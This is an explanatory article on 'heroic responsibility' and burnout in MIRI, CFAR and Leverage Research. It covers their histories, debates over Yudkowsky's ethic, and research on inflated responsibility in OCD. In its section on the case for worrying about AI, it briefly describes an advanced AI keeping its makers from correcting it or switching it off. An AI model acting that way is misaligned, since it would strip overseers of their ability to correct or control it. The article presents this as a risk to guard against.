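# Heroic responsibility, urgency and burnout in organizations founded by rationalists

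## What were MIRI, CFAR and Leverage Research, and what did they hope to do?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and Leverage Research are small American nonprofits. MIRI works on the danger that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may pose to humanity. CFAR taught people to reason better. Leverage set out to improve the world by first understanding the human mind. All three drew on the rationalist community, which grew up around the essays of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and LessWrong, the web forum he started in 2009. They also had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good.

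Yudkowsky called the community's ethic "heroic responsibility", which means treating an outcome as yours to secure whatever your role, with no excuse if it fails. In late 2021 several former members published accounts of fear, guilt and breakdown in and around these organizations, and some of their colleagues disputed these accounts. They are hard to understand without knowing the argument about AI that brought many of these people together.

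### The case for worrying about AI

In 2000, Yudkowsky founded MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then examined that assumption and decided it was completely wrong. Around 2003, he turned the institute to what researchers now call the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system's aims match what people would want. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, gives this history in MIRI's January 2024 strategy update.

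Members came to share roughly the following argument. Intelligence can exceed the human level, so machines will probably surpass people one day, and a machine that is good at designing machines could then improve itself. Intelligence doesn't make a system kind. The system will pursue whatever goals its makers gave it, deliberately or by accident, and most possible goals give no particular weight to human beings. A system that can outthink its makers can also keep them from correcting it or switching it off, so a mistake in its goals may be permanent. Someone therefore has to learn how to get the goals right before anyone builds the system.

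In the 2000s, almost nobody was working on AI safety. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the standard university textbook on AI first mentioned "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's early term for the problem, in its third edition, at the end of 2009. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI from 2015, said that top academics began to take an interest at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

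By 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI's leaders still believed that little of the right work was being done. Bourgon wrote that they saw most of the newer field as working on questions that didn't address the core difficulty. So people could still believe that the problem rested on a handful of people after many more had joined the field, if they thought the newcomers were working on the wrong thing.

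Not everyone who cared about doing good thought MIRI was the right group to pursue its mission. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell explained at length on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend MIRI to donors.

### MIRI and CFAR

The institute's argument sounded strange, so it needed people who were willing to hear it out. In 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. The book probably became the Sequences, a long series of blog posts on how to think, which he finished in 2009 and which supplied the first material for LessWrong. According to Timelines Wiki, the institute that year described LessWrong as a key place for recruitment, and many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. In 2010 Yudkowsky began *Harry Potter and the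 Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel that recasts Harry Potter as a young scientist. Several of MIRI's larger donors came to it through the novel.

The rationalist community was therefore partly a by-product of a search for AI researchers and their backers. Bourgon lists it among the main things MIRI was trying to build between about 2006 and 2012.

Donations give a sense of MIRI's scale. The investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of gifts in the winter of 2005–06 and remained an important funder until 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a software billionaire, helped match $125,000 in 2010–11. A fundraiser in 2017 brought in $2.5 million from over 300 donors. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to EA, gave $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the research it had reviewed. In 2020 it granted MIRI $7.7 million over two years.

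For most of the period that the 2021 accounts describe, MIRI was a research group. It cut back on public outreach in 2013 to focus on mathematics, then added a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In November 2018 Soares announced that most of its research would stay private by default. Such rules are meant to guard against what the community calls infohazards, true information thought likely to cause harm if it spreads. A result that helps make AI safe may also help somebody build it sooner. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the 2017 push had "largely failed". MIRI has since turned mostly to policymakers and the public, and its end-of-year update for 2024 calls an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments act together to suspend frontier AI research.

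Jessica Taylor's reasons for joining MIRI show what it offered recruits. She finished a master's degree at Stanford with job offers from Google and MIRI, and chose MIRI in 2015 knowing that it paid less. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), which is mostly critical, Taylor says she chose MIRI because the problem seemed far more important than anything she would do at Google, the colleagues were smart and ambitious, and the mathematics was fun.

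CFAR came out of the same recruiting problem. Yudkowsky had found that people often dismissed AI risk or struggled to think clearly about it, and in 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to do something about that. The EA Forum's entry on the *Center for Applied Rationality* gives 2012 as the founding year and names Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as founders. (The legal shell is a year older. It began as the "Feynman Foundation".)

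CFAR's main product was a residential workshop that taught people to notice common errors of judgment and form better mental habits. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, CFAR ran between four and nine of its main workshops in each year for which it published figures, usually with about 32 participants, and counted 909 alumni by July 2017. CFAR rarely advertised. Jennifer Kahn's *The Happiness Code* (2016), a profile in the New York Times Magazine, reported that people tended to hear of the workshops from co-workers, usually at tech companies, or through LessWrong.

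Kahn also reported that CFAR's first money came from MIRI. Later the largest share came from Open Philanthropy, which made a two-year grant of $1,035,000 in 2016 and renewed it at about the same size in 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* says that it valued the workshops chiefly because they drew people into EA, and notes CFAR's particular interest in a "talent pipeline" for work on AI risk.

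CFAR's staff wrote in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (December 2016) that they cared a lot about AI safety in particular, and that better thinking would help that work more than additional supporters would. They planned to focus on AI researchers and graduate students, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks". They would keep running general workshops, partly because CFAR needed the income. Some readers were uneasy. One workshop graduate had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be separate", given that the two shared staff and an office. Another commenter, who agreed that AI safety mattered, feared that participants would now feel pressure to accept the community's view of it instead of thinking it through for themselves.

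### Leverage Research

Leverage Research was not an AI safety organization, which is easy to miss because so much of the 2021 argument compared it with MIRI and CFAR.

The philosopher Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011. The fullest history is *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (2026), by the journalist Lydia Laurenson. Professional fact-checkers reviewed the article, but Laurenson discloses that one of her major sources is a close friend, and she had a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has also funded MIRI and CFAR. She describes a plan that Anders drew up as a chart of about ten boxes, from "Answer all philosophical questions" to "Improve the world as much as possible". Anders thought that the world's worst problems persisted mainly because people lacked insight into human behavior, more than because they lacked money or technology. Anders made this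 case to Jaan Tallinn at a Singularity Summit, the annual conference that MIRI ran until 2012, and showed him a spreadsheet that logged more than a hundred hours of work a week. Tallinn gave $100,000, and Peter Thiel later gave several hundred thousand.

Staff could study almost anything, but they mainly studied psychology and sociology. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe (2019), who had led the Centre for Effective Altruism before she joined Leverage, described the early organization as closer to a research community than to an ordinary employer, with little central management or interest in publishing. Some research stayed private because it seemed dangerous to share, another case of infohazard reasoning, though writing it up also took time. Staff also helped EA get started by running conferences in 2013 and 2014. Hesketh-Rowe uses "Leverage 1.0" for Leverage and its linked groups from 2011 to 2019.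 One of those groups was Paradigm Academy, a for-profit company that sold training and incubated startups. In 2019 Anders broke up Leverage 1.0, and most of the staff left. A much smaller Leverage Research still exists and focuses on how young sciences develop.

Anders's recruits heard that they could work on making AI go well if they liked, and new staff read a summary of what to take seriously in the field. But Laurenson writes that most of them ruled this work out early because they concluded that nobody could do it safely. So an explanation of what went wrong at Leverage can't be based on AI deadlines, even if people there had much the same sense that the world needed saving.

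The people involved in the three organizations overlapped considerably. One early Leverage employee found LessWrong through an environmental website, then became a visiting fellow at MIRI. He gave half his salary from a startup job to people working on AI, then redirected the money to Anders, and finally joined Leverage. Another discovered the rationalists through the Harry Potter novel, volunteered at an EA conference in 2015, and chose Leverage's job offer over offers from several EA organizations.

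### Work, housing and self-improvement

MIRI moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and over the next decade a close-knit community formed around Berkeley and Oakland. In 2015 CFAR staff ran a summer programme through which MIRI found new employees. From 2018 the two organizations jointly held workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. Rationalists lived in group houses, and in 2017 CFAR helped organize a competition between the houses. Taylor met many of her friends through LessWrong, MIRI and the Berkeley community.

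Leverage was much more enclosed. Within about a year of settling in Oakland, the group had outgrown a large house and moved to a four-storey apartment building by Lake Merritt, where many staff lived and worked. Colleagues dated one another, and Anders dated employees. Laurenson reports that many members lived in buildings Leverage's leaders controlled, and that members from abroad held visas tied to their jobs. A falling-out at work therefore put these members' homes at risk too and perhaps, for those from abroad, their right to stay in the country.

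Self-improvement was part of all this work. The community's slang for it is "debugging", which means examining and changing one's own or another person's beliefs, habits and motives, as a programmer looks for faults in code. At Leverage the basic method was "charting". A person described an unwanted behavior, usually to a colleague, and drew boxes and arrows linking it to the beliefs that seemed to sustain it. The pair then tried to change a belief. One man who felt acutely uneasy walking past strangers traced the feeling to ideas about whom society labels creepy. He talked these ideas over until they no longer seemed true, then felt calm, and was less anxious in public afterwards. This is one person's memory with nothing to compare it to, but it explains why people were enthusiastic about charting. Most people who used it hoped to work harder and accomplish more. Few had any professional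 training in psychology, and the person helping might be a housemate or a boss.

### Scrupulosity, burnout and psychosis

The accounts from 2021 and the replies to them use several clinical words, sometimes loosely.

Scrupulosity is persistent, excessive fear of having done wrong. Clinicians often treat it as a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder, though they differ on how to classify it. A thought brings on guilt or dread (the obsession), and the person does something to relieve the feeling (the compulsion). The relief doesn't last, but the person learns to do the same thing again. A devout person may repeat prayers of absolution for hours, and a secular person may keep tightening the rules of a diet or a budget. The compulsion can also be entirely mental, which makes it hard to spot because hours of anxious moral reasoning can feel like careful work on a problem.

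Burnout is exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness caused by chronic stress at work. The World Health Organization classifies it as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. It can look like the opposite of scrupulosity because a burnt-out person may have stopped caring about the work, which a scrupulous person can't do.

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, in the form of hallucinations, delusions or badly disordered thinking. "Psychotic break" is the informal term for its onset. People with scrupulosity often suspect that their fear is out of proportion but can't stop feeling it, whereas a person with a delusion is convinced that it is true. The two can occur together, and Taylor describes intense scrupulosity during a psychotic break in 2017. Burnout, unlike scrupulosity and psychosis, is defined partly by its cause. Calling an episode scrupulosity or psychosis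 leaves open whether a job, a drug, an inherited vulnerability or something else caused it.

### Timeline, 2000 to 2021

Dates for MIRI and CFAR mostly follow Timelines Wiki; those for Leverage follow Laurenson and Hesketh-Rowe.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute, later MIRI |
| About 2003 | The institute turns from speeding up AI to making it safe |
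| February 2005 | The institute moves to the Bay Area |
| February 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong |
| February 2010 | The first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* appears |
| 2011 | Anders founds Leverage Research |
| 2012 | CFAR takes its name and begins regular workshops |
| January 2013 | The Singularity Institute renames itself MIRI |
| December 2016 | CFAR announces its focus on AI safety |
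| November 2018 | MIRI announces that most of its research will stay private by default |
| June 2019 | Anders dissolves Leverage 1.0 |
| December 2020 | Soares writes that MIRI's 2017 research push has largely failed |
| September to December 2021 | Former members of Leverage and MIRI, among them Zoe Curzi and Jessica Taylor, publish their accounts, and others reply |

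## What does "heroic responsibility" mean?

The phrase "heroic responsibility" comes from chapter 75 of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which Hermione Granger is trying to stop the bullying at Hogwarts and Harry tells her that reporting it to Professor McGonagall isn't enough. The chapter came out no later than August 2012, when readers were already arguing about the idea. The copy on LessWrong is dated March 2015 because the site uploaded it later. In LessWrong's reference entry, *Heroic Responsibility*, the concept includes a duty not to shift any of the responsibility onto other people.

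The speech that LessWrong quotes contains three separate claims, and people who argue about heroic responsibility often have different ones in mind.

Part of heroic responsibility, as Harry explains it, is that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault." By this standard, Hermione is to blame if a bully hurts another girl.

Heroic responsibility also can't be handed to someone in authority. Harry says that even if Hermione tells McGonagall about a problem, Hermione is still responsible for what happens, and McGonagall isn't. He means that she must do more than check whether McGonagall acted. Following the school rules doesn't excuse her either, and neither does someone else being in charge.

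The last claim is that trying your best is no excuse, and that Hermione's job isn't finished until she has made the other girls permanently safe.

Someone can accept part of the idea of heroic responsibility and reject the rest. A nurse who reports a wrong dose, then goes back to make sure somebody corrected it, doesn't treat the report as the end of her job. She needn't believe that an uncorrected dose would be her fault if the pharmacist ignored her twice.

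A LessWrong commenter made a similar distinction in 2025 using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the credit or blame for a joint result. Each person's share is the average difference they make by joining, taken over every order in which the people involved could have joined. Suppose the bullying stops only if Hermione and McGonagall both act. Whoever joins second makes the difference, and each is second in half of the possible orders, so each gets half the credit or blame. Under Harry's rule, Hermione gets all of it. If McGonagall applied the same rule to herself, the two of them would carry 200% of the blame. The commenter concluded that heroic responsibility is inaccurate as a belief about blame but can still be useful for deciding what to do, especially when everyone is waiting for somebody else to act.

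Harry's advice may not be the best way to stop the bullying. One reader argued that a serious crackdown by McGonagall would probably last far longer than anything Harry could arrange. Talking to her would also give Harry a chance to find out if he had misread the situation.

### Yudkowsky's essays on effort

The claim about effort is older than the novel. In "Trying to Try", published on 1 October 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a person who sets out to "try" replaces their original goal with the much easier one of having made an effort. They can reach that goal by working just hard enough to convince themselves that they tried. "Shut up and do the impossible!" followed a week later, with advice for people facing problems that look hopeless. LessWrong files both essays under heroic responsibility.

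This is a reasonable point about how people fool themselves. An unsafe AI system doesn't become safer because its makers worked hard. But you can agree with that and still think that someone who worked hard and failed has nothing to be ashamed of. Harry adds the shame when he says that trying your best isn't an *excuse*, because he is judging the person as well as warning her about the result.

Readers disagreed about whether Harry speaks for Yudkowsky. One pointed out in 2014 that Yudkowsky had never endorsed everything Harry says. Another replied that heroic responsibility is a recurring theme in the Sequences and that Yudkowsky plainly meant it to apply to real life.

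Yudkowsky's own contribution to that discussion supports the second reader. His partner had seasonal depression, and commercial light boxes hadn't worked. So his partner was spending the northern winter in Chile, and Yudkowsky had ordered 25 LED bulbs to turn a ceiling into an artificial sky. He doubted that he would have done either without "that strange concept of responsibility". He wrote that huge numbers of people have the condition, but he didn't see them moving continents or wiring up their own lights. He supposed that some part of their brain felt they had done enough once they had tried the light boxes.

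This is heroic responsibility at its most appealing. It got him to look for another solution after the standard one had failed, regardless of whose fault the depression was. Yudkowsky also added a limit that Harry's speech lacks. He wrote that nobody can make a heroic effort to save everyone, and quoted the novel's Dumbledore, who tells Harry that a chessboard has only one king.

### What it would mean on a hospital ward

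Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg began that discussion on 29 October 2014, and it drew more than 200 comments. She was an intensive care nurse who had read the novel. She found the idea persuasive but couldn't see what following it would involve at work.

She quoted the blogger Scott Alexander on his time as a hospital intern. In his example, he sees an odd test result and mentions it to a specialist, who orders a scan without knowing how the scan works. A technician produces a number without knowing much about why anyone wants it. Another specialist names a drug, a pharmacist works out the dose, and a nurse who knows none of this gives it to the patient, who gets better. Alexander concluded that an intern has to give up some delusions of heroism and become a good gear in a very large machine.

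One of Dixon-Luinenburg's patients shows how little a nurse may be able to do. He was in heart failure, and fluid was backing up into his lungs. The drugs that remove the fluid could have destroyed his already failing kidneys. A ventilator would have helped him breathe, but given his weight and other illnesses, it would probably have kept him in hospital for six months. The doctor put off using one, and Dixon-Luinenburg thought the doctor had good reason to. It's hard to say what a nurse who accepts no excuses should have done differently.

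Dixon-Luinenburg herself predicted that if average people in average conditions took up the ethic, they would all interfere with each other's work and 99% would quit a year later. The 99% is a guess, but several commenters shared her worry. One suggested a sensible alternative, building habits and teams that work well enough that no patient's health depends on one person choosing to be heroic. Another worried that if Alice makes a mistake, and Bob and Carol are equally responsible because they didn't stop her, the hospital can't hold Alice to account.

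A defender replied that these critics had applied the idea too narrowly, because someone who takes responsibility for the whole outcome also has to count the harm of disrupting a system that mostly works. If stepping in would do more harm than good on average, the heroic thing is to keep quiet while other people make mistakes.

That answers the objection, but it means that under heroic responsibility, a nurse on a well-run ward should do roughly what her job description says. The difference is that she is still at fault if the patient dies.

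Another commenter thought that the kind of goal matters. Some things need doing only once, such as inventing a technology that secures a good future for everyone. Caring for patients has to be done again every day, and the commenter doubted that anyone could take heroic responsibility for it without giving up nursing to work on the root causes. People at MIRI thought of AI safety as a one-time problem that somebody had to get right before the first powerful system existed, so heroic responsibility could make good sense to them even if it makes little sense for a nurse.

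Dixon-Luinenburg wrote that heroic responsibility was now part of her values and that she would probably leave nursing. She decided not to tell the other nurses about the idea, although she thought they were competent and caring. She expected them either to feel that she looked down on them or to adopt the idea and burn out. This bothered her, because she wanted rationality to help everyone.

### The case for sidekicks

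By then she had already given herself a different answer in *The Importance of Sidekicks*, which she wrote for her own blog after a CFAR alumni reunion in August 2014 and had reposted on LessWrong by early January 2015. The post grew out of a CFAR session about having an "aura of destiny", which meant roughly seeing yourself as the person you will be in 25 years, after you have saved the world. Dixon-Luinenburg said this didn't feel like her, and a friend suggested she think of Samwise, Frodo's loyal companion in *The Lord of the Rings*.

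The suggestion was a relief to her. People in the community had often seemed baffled that she wanted to be a nurse, and some had tried to change her. She said it was hard to hear that she wasn't good enough and that she owed it to the world to become ambitious. She had thought about leaving because of the community's focus on heroes, and she suspected it was driving away others like her. She also argued that the focus was bad strategy, because heroes need help and capable helpers were even scarcer than heroes.

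Yudkowsky replied in the comments, endorsing her view and apologizing for any part he had played in making people "focus too much on the hero thing". He wrote that every hero needs a lot of non-heroes, and that he wanted to validate them but didn't know how. He wasn't sure it was his place to, because he hadn't made the same sacrifices, if they were sacrifices at all.

Dixon-Luinenburg's sidekick lets someone else choose the mission but keeps Harry's total commitment to the result. She promises to stick by her Frodo "whatever it takes" and to make sure that he succeeds. This worried one commenter, who thought that people who call themselves sidekicks risk being exploited by people who call themselves heroes, and that healthy communities discourage such labels. Dixon-Luinenburg answered that she craved being useful and didn't think the desire unhealthy. She admitted that she was always tempted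 to give a project too much, and compared this to saying yes to every overtime shift, but said that in her limited experience leaders tended to discourage this. That is somewhat reassuring if the leader is considerate, but it leaves the sidekick's protection up to the leader.

### Do people choose what they are responsible for?

In November 2025 John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, noticed that the forum had no post explaining heroic responsibility to newcomers, and wrote one. He imagines that he owns a car dealership. A customer has bought a faulty car, and the sales, legal, repair and finance departments keep passing the complaint around. Because fixing it is nobody else's job, the owner has to do it. It is also the owner's problem if Bob, who handles the advertising, doesn't send out the ads, or if an outside ad agency loses the order in its own bureaucracy. Wentworth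 says that it doesn't matter whose fault any of this is. His version keeps Harry's claims about authority and effort but leaves out the one about blame.

Several readers thought he had picked the wrong example, since everybody already expects owners to look after their businesses. They said heroic responsibility means taking on something nobody expects of you. One cited E. D. Morel, a clerk at a British shipping company in the 1890s, who noticed that ships were carrying guns and manacles to the Congo and coming back with rubber. He worked out that people there were being robbed at gunpoint, and made it his mission to stop it. Another cited Oskar Schindler, who had a factory to run during a war and saved about 1,200 Jews. The same commenter also cited Yudkowsky, as a private citizen who had decided it was up to him to save the world from AI.

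Wentworth summarized heroic responsibility by saying that if nobody else is actually going to solve a problem, it's his job to make sure it gets solved. One critic replied that countless problems will go unsolved, so taken literally, this seems to make all of them Wentworth's job, which is absurd. If the idea only means that people should pick the problems where they can do the most good, the critic couldn't see how it differed from ordinary EA advice.

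One defender answered that people choose heroic responsibility rather than having it assigned to them, and that someone who declines a problem hasn't failed in a duty. Another said that it covers every part of the problems you have taken on, but not other people's problems.

Another commenter had found it much harder to set limits on the idea. A friend had threatened suicide and told him it would be his fault if her life was ruined. He called heroic responsibility "immensely toxic" in that situation. He left the friendship after deciding that fixing her life was her own job and that he had already helped plenty. Staying hadn't been helping her anyway. He wasn't sure he would have left sooner if he had never heard of the idea, but it wouldn't have surprised him.

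Someone asked whether responsibility still counts as heroic when another person forces it on you. He reasoned from Harry's words that if it's always your fault and there are no excuses, then "she pushed this onto me" doesn't count as an excuse either. A defender replied that the idea is for cases where you want to do everything you can, and that it's fine to care about yourself and refuse.

The scene supports the defenders' reading that the duty applies only to someone who has signed up. Hermione has already decided to fight the bullies when Harry talks to her, and he is describing what being a heroine involves. But the speech itself contains no such condition, and Harry tells Hermione that she isn't thinking responsibly without asking how much she wants to take on.

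Similarly, one defender said that heroic responsibility includes recognizing when to give up. That is good advice, but it's hard to find in Harry's speech, where he says the job isn't finished until the girls are safe for good. The defenders improved on Harry's version, but people who knew only the famous quotation wouldn't have learned of the improvements.

Choosing your problems also limits how many you take on, but not how large they are. A defender of the idea accepted that someone could choose to take responsibility for the whole world. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone can choose only that problem and still feel responsible for the whole world. Other people can influence the choice too. Jessica Taylor later said that people around her had encouraged her to take on more.

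### Does it distort judgment?

A person may choose a problem freely and still reason badly about it. An exchange on the EA Forum addressed this point. It began when an EA organizer who posts as kuhanj published a talk given to people who run university groups. The speaker quoted Harry's speech and said that the world would be much better if effective altruists felt more heroic responsibility. The speaker argued that they had become timid since the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a prominent EA donor later convicted of fraud. The speaker condemned what FTX had done but regretted the loss of its ambition and urgency.

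A critic replied that the ethic's track record was poor even without FTX. A hundred people who each solve 1% of a problem will solve it, but if each tries to solve the whole thing and gets 0.01% of the way, 99% of it remains. The critic had also seen people who followed the ethic leave useful jobs because they couldn't see how the job would solve everything, cut corners that turned out to matter, and neglect management and maintenance. They would tell themselves that even a 1% chance of success made a plan worthwhile, when the real chance was more like 0.0001%. The critic agreed that someone with perfect judgment could take on heroic responsibility and avoid all these mistakes but, since people don't have perfect judgment, thought it safer to lean towards doing things the normal way.

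kuhanj didn't see strong enough evidence that the ethic does more harm than good. The harm that people cause by taking too little responsibility is harder to see, because it consists of things they never did, such as rich people not giving to the poor. kuhanj had never heard of anyone who turned down a job because it wouldn't solve everything. The disagreement came down to how well the world will go if people carry on as normal, and how easy it is to do good compared with doing harm. kuhanj was gloomy about the former and fairly optimistic about the latter, provided that people stick to things that common sense also recognizes as good.

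Neither side had much evidence. The talk's examples included Schindler and Harriet Tubman, who are famous because they succeeded, and nobody keeps a list of people who took on as much and achieved nothing or made things worse. The critic relied on impressions of a community they knew well. Still, their views overlapped. kuhanj liked Harry's speech but rejected the idea that "everything is my fault", and granted that going overboard can be a problem for effective altruists who really do put impact first. The critic was happy for the wider world to become more like EA, and only wanted to give different advice to people already in EA. Whether the advice is good seems to depend on who hears it, and MIRI and CFAR were looking for people who already cared a great deal.

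Other critics worried more about what heroes might do to everyone else. A few days after Wentworth's explanation, the LessWrong user Dumbledore's Army posted *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral*, which points out that villains take heroic responsibility too. Both Martin Luther King and Osama bin Laden could have decided that leading a movement wasn't their job. The post asks readers to check whether a goal is right before cheering on the person pursuing it.

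Another critic thought that the idea, or something like it, was helping to drive the race between AI companies, since each could say it was trying to save the world. This critic argued that people are bad at noticing their own biases, so societies rely on boards, courts and informed consent to limit the damage. In the critic's view, an ethic that accepts no excuses encourages people to ignore a board's decision if it gets in the way of the mission. One defender doubted that the heads of AI companies think in these terms. The defender also said that Yudkowsky had written at length about keeping to moral rules when the stakes are high, so a hero has to succeed without breaking them.

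Harry's speech doesn't settle the matter. He tells Hermione not to hide behind school rules, which are very different from the rule against fraud. But he also tells her to do "whatever it takes", and the moral limits that the defender had in mind come from elsewhere in Yudkowsky's writing.

*Does Somebody Have To*, a speech written for the rationalist winter gathering Secular Solstice, takes a gentler line. It accepts that sometimes a job needs doing and nobody else will do it, but asks listeners how they know this is one of those times before they take responsibility for the world. That is a factual question, and for AI safety it became harder to answer as the field grew.

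## How can world-saving stakes and short deadlines turn into guilt and overwork?

Suppose someone decides that somebody has to work on AI risk, and that they are one of the few people who can. They still have to decide when to stop working each day. They now hold four beliefs that are much harder to live with together than separately: the stakes could hardly be higher, very few people are working on the problem, they will be at fault if it goes unsolved, and no amount of work is enough until the world is safe. A firefighter also faces high stakes with few colleagues, but the shift ends, another crew takes over, and nobody blames the first crew for the next day's fires.

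The lack of a stopping point matters a great deal. *Escaping the anxiety trap*, an EA Forum post, compares aiming to do as much as you can to pursuing infinity, because however much you do this week, the amount left looks just as large. Limits are easier to set for donations. In *You're enough*, a productivity coach admires people who give away half their income but doesn't expect it, and deeply respects those who give 10%. The coach wants people to feel the same way about effort, having seen many ambitious effective altruists struggle to meet expectations that had little to do with what they could currently manage.

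### What an evening off costs

A rough calculation shows how the guilt can arise. Suppose that 100 people each work 2,000 hours a year for ten years, a total of 2 million hours, and that their work cuts the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 80 million lives in expectation, or 40 for each hour worked. Watching a three-hour film instead of working would then mean 120 fewer lives saved in expectation. These inputs are invented, and anyone who also counts future generations will get a far larger number.

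This is the wrong way to judge an evening off. Forty lives an hour is the average over all 2 million hours, but someone deciding whether to work tonight needs to know what three more hours would add. People usually do the most useful things first, so extra hours tend to add less. If the reduction in risk grew with the square root of the hours worked, for example, doubling the hours would cut the risk by 1.4 points instead of 2, and one more hour would be worth 20 lives, half the average.

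The calculation also gives a tired hour the same value as a fresh one. Suppose three hours of work tonight achieve as much as an hour and a half in the morning, and the lost sleep reduces tomorrow's work by two hours' worth. Staying late then loses half an hour of work overall, so at 20 lives an hour, going home would save ten more people than staying.

The argument that rest is good for the work gives you a reason to go home tonight. But if that is the only reason to rest, you have no excuse to stop until you're tired, and then you ought to rest as efficiently as possible.

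### When rest becomes a duty

In a 2022 memoir on the EA Forum, a former EA organizer described trying to measure both his money and his time in children's lives. He had read an article that proposed counting money in dead children, at about $800 each, then the supposed cost of saving a child's life through charity. He was young and had little money, but he was good at fundraising and thought he could raise $800 in a couple of hours. He concluded that spending those hours watching a film meant letting a child die, which made him a murderer.

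He began working 12 to 14 hours a day, including weekends. He gave up art, girlfriends, old friends, phone calls to his mother and the hope of becoming a father. He also asked the article's author for a sequel about wasted time. The author declined and warned him that nobody can be fully effective all the time "without going crazy".

After a couple of years he was tiring, and decided he had been wrong to neglect his own needs. He went back to films, poems and friends so that he could keep working. It didn't help, because part of him was always impatient for them to refresh him faster. When he danced, he wondered how to make it useful. Eventually he couldn't work, then could hardly get out of bed, and came to want to die.

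From 2018 to 2021 he spent most of his time lying down. He tried therapy, antidepressants, exercise and many other things, but he writes that he was afraid they might work, because he would then have to turn himself back into an instrument. For part of this time he drew a salary from Paradigm Academy, the company linked to Leverage, and tried some of the group's psychological techniques. He found them impressive and still uses many of them, but he feared their purpose, which was to remove whatever stopped people from working on the world's biggest problems.

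He believes a philosophical mistake was at the root of it. The philosopher Peter Singer asks students whether they would have an obligation to wade into a pond and save a drowning child, and they agree that they would. The memoirist instead asked himself whether he would still want to save the child if nothing he did could ever make him a bad person, and found that he would. He decided that he had wanted to help all along, and had been using obligation as a whip to make himself do it. When he put a similar question to his Twitter followers, 96% of the 697 who answered said yes, though he points out that they weren't a representative sample.

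This is one man's memory of a severe depression, and it can't show whether the belief caused the depression or the depression made the belief so powerful. AI safety combines huge stakes with short deadlines, but the calculation that frightened him was about charity for poor children and had no deadline. Huge stakes with no stopping point were apparently enough to frighten him.

He thinks his experience is common among the most devoted effective altruists. An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, discussing a similar claim, thought such despair was less common than it looked. The employee saw it much more often in people who knew EA mainly through the internet than in people who worked at EA organizations. The employee suggested that a job gives you one part of the problem to look after, and that without one it's easier to feel you should be doing everything. People who find jobs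 may also be happier to begin with.

### Inflated responsibility

Clinical psychologists know a similar pattern from obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Most people have unwelcome thoughts about accidents or harm and let them pass. In psychologist Paul Salkovskis's model, someone with OCD takes such a thought as a sign that they must prevent the harm, and they check, wash or pray to try to prevent it. Cougle, Lee and Salkovskis, in *Are responsibility beliefs inflated in non-checking OCD patients?* (accepted for publication in 2006), describe a tendency to treat failing to prevent harm as equal to causing it. They also note that studies of these beliefs usually mixed several kinds of OCD, so the model may fit some patients better than others.

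Parts of heroic responsibility resemble a belief studied in people with obsessive compulsive disorder. *The Cognitive Profile of Persons with Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* lists a clinical questionnaire statement in which a person who has imagined something going wrong accepts a duty to prevent it. Harry tells Hermione nearly the same thing. Agreeing with the statement isn't a diagnosis, and a safety engineer has good reason to agree with it. The clinical question is whether the person can ever stop thinking about what might go wrong.

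Several experiments have tested the effects of changing how responsible people feel. In *Perceived responsibility and compulsive checking*, Lopatka and Rachman (1995) did this with 30 people who had OCD. When the patients felt less responsible, their discomfort and urge to check fell significantly. Making them feel more responsible had less clear effects. They panicked more and thought criticism was more likely, but their urge to check showed only an upward trend.

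*Responsibility and obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Arntz, Voncken and Goosen, 2007) compared people with OCD, people with other anxiety disorders and people with neither on a sorting task with either high or low responsibility. Under high responsibility, the OCD patients checked more and reported more OCD-like experiences. *Enhanced perceived responsibility decreases metamemory but not memory accuracy in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Moritz, Wahl and colleagues, 2007) used a computerized memory test with 28 people with OCD and 28 healthy people. Added responsibility made the patients less confident in their memories but didn't make those memories less accurate.

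A person can feel less sure of their work because more depends on it, even if the work is no worse. Someone checking a stove can see that it's off, but someone working on AI safety can't check whether today's work reduced the risk of extinction.

The experiment most relevant to deciding when to stop work for the day used healthy volunteers. *Emotional Reasoning and Psychopathology*, a 2021 review, describes how the psychologists MacDonald and Davey had people correct a text full of errors. Some decided when to stop by asking "Did I do as much as I can?" and others by asking whether they felt like continuing. Among people in a bad mood, those using the first rule checked more. A likely explanation is that they took their mood as a sign that they hadn't yet done enough. Other researchers objected that the effect appeared only when the task was complicated, but AI alignment work is complicated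 too. Still, the experiment tested only proofreading, so it is limited evidence about years of overwork.

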